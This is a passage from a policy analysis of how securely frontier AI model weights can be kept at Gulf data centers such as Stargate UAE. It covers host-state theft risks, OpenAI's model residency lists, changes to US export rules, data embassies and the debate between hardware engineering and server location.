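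OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* stresses coordination with the US government but gives no specifics about protecting weights. Cisco's contribution is "zero-trust" security, which usually means a network that checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Those checks don't cover a device in a memory slot, because it doesn't use the network.

War has made the site's future less certain. Iranian missiles and drones have hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and a video from Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In September, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. Missile strikes don't give anyone the weights, but a year of power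 cuts, emergency repairs and replaced parts would give a host state ample excuses to install a device, and a developer could hardly treat every unexplained restart as suspicious.

### Which models stay at home?

In August 2026 OpenAI began letting business and university customers in the UAE have their requests processed entirely on GPUs inside the country. It had offered the same in the United States and Europe since January, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). At first only GPT-5.2, then about eight months old, was available in the UAE (Middle East AI News, *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*). By October OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In late November, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed the whole GPT-5.6 family for the UAE but not the newer GPT-6 models, a limit it did not set for Europe.

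OpenAI gives no reason for the list, which looks like a policy of keeping the strongest models out of the Gulf. A slow rollout would explain it about as well as caution does, because the UAE service also lacks features that have little to do with weights, such as improved memory. No developer seems to have announced that it keeps its best models in its home country for fear of a host state.

Sending each model abroad six months late would be a sensible policy, whether or not OpenAI has adopted it. The delay gives the host state a less valuable model to take and less time to benefit from it before free models catch up. It needs no new hardware and works even if every other protection fails. But customers in the host country get an older model, and some will send their data abroad for the newer one, which defeats the purpose of a local data center.

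### What Washington requires

US rules control which chips reach the Gulf. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) says the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced it.

| Date | US measure | AI chips for the UAE | Model weights |
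|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters need a license | Exporters need a license for the most advanced closed models |
| September to November 2025 | Individual licenses | Allowed, with security conditions | No published condition |
| July 2026 | New status for the UAE | Approved buyers need no license | No condition |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | New limits on data centers that serve Chinese companies | The export category for weights disappears |

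The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies buy advanced AI chips without a license. Eight American companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Anthropic, can also do so. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so until April 2027, after which they need a new approval unless they have become US companies.

The rule has two drawbacks for protecting the weights. The approved agencies include the Ministry of Defense, so a state laboratory could order the developer's type of accelerator to practice on. Just Security also reports that the security conditions attached to earlier shipments no longer apply, which may make weights harder to protect because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

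In November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. This also removed the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rest of the new rule is mostly about keeping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

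A license requirement for exporting weights would have restrained the developer, not the host state, so losing it doesn't in itself make theft easier. But the US government could have used it to require tamper-resistant hardware or keys held outside the host state before a model left the country. Now that decision is mostly up to the developer, which has an interest in the revenue.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, called the approval of chip exports a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership". The UAE also has a practical reason not to steal models. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost about $38 billion by 2028, and a host state caught stealing a model could lose its supply of chips, its American partners and its plan to become an AI hub. A state that can legally rent a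 model is unlikely to find stealing it worth those losses. However, this deterrent depends on detection, and a state that copies an attestation key may leave no trace.

### Embassies for data

Governments have a legal tool for the same problem, the data embassy. This is a data center, or part of one, whose host state promises to treat another country's data somewhat like the files in that country's embassy.

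In the best-known example, Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a government data center in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the site without Estonia's permission, and the equipment is exempt from search and seizure. Estonia worried mainly about losing its records in a cyberattack or an invasion at home, so it looked for a host it already trusted. A developer that goes abroad for cheap electricity has less choice of host.

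Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law that describes three types of hub. The first would serve a foreign government directly. In the second and third, companies would operate the data centers, and foreign law would govern the data inside. American courts might then have jurisdiction over an American developer's servers near Riyadh. The first two types require an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government, so a developer couldn't arrange either one alone.

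Such a promise covers lawful compulsion, the threat that technical protection handles worst. If the host state's law forbids its police from ordering a copy of the weights, the operator has grounds to refuse, and local employees no longer have to choose between their employer and prison. The promise also makes a violation a matter between governments instead of a company's private complaint.

But diplomatic immunity has failed to prevent both open seizure and covert tampering. When Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, with their government's later approval, the staff shredded what documents they could. The Iranians pieced many of the documents back together by hand and published them. In Moscow, the Soviet Union bugged the US embassy's typewriters without seizing the building. The US National Security Agency found hidden devices in 16 of them in 1984, some of which had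 been recording keystrokes for years. The typewriters are the closer parallel to a memory interposer, because they kept working while they were bugged.

### Can engineering make up for location?

IAPS is more hopeful. It recommends a security standard for AI data centers that governments could write into their export requirements, and public funding to harden chips against side channels. If chipmakers restored freshness to memory, accelerators fetched their own keys and enclosures erased those keys, a foreign site could be much safer than any is today. Nothing published so far refutes this claim about what engineers could build.

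Supporters of this view can also question whether the weights are safe at home. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading AI companies were only finishing RAND's second security level and moving toward the third. A capable state could therefore try to steal the weights over the network from the developer's own offices, without hosting anything. Someone who insists on keeping weights at home should explain why a data center there would protect them better.

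People who think the security of model weights depends on where the servers are can accept that servers at home are also at risk. A developer can call the police, replace a bad guard and inspect a server whenever it likes at home, but needs the host state's permission to do these things abroad. ANSSI's advice to choose a trusted provider reflects this difference. Nevo's plan for government-owned SL5 facilities depends even more clearly on a friendly government. Thiergart also calls it an open question whether a model could still answer requests under SL5 protection.

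The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. Good hardware in Abu Dhabi may protect weights from a hacker or a gang better than careless practice in California. But on today's hardware, those who stress location have the stronger argument when the attacker is a host state with a year and a cooperative operator. Better engineering would make location matter less, especially if it made theft detectable, because the UAE's $38 billion incentive not to steal weights only works if someone would find out. Detection would require tamper alarms and inspections. The public announcements about the Gulf sites mention cybersecurity, physical security and trust, but not a developer's right to send an inspector.
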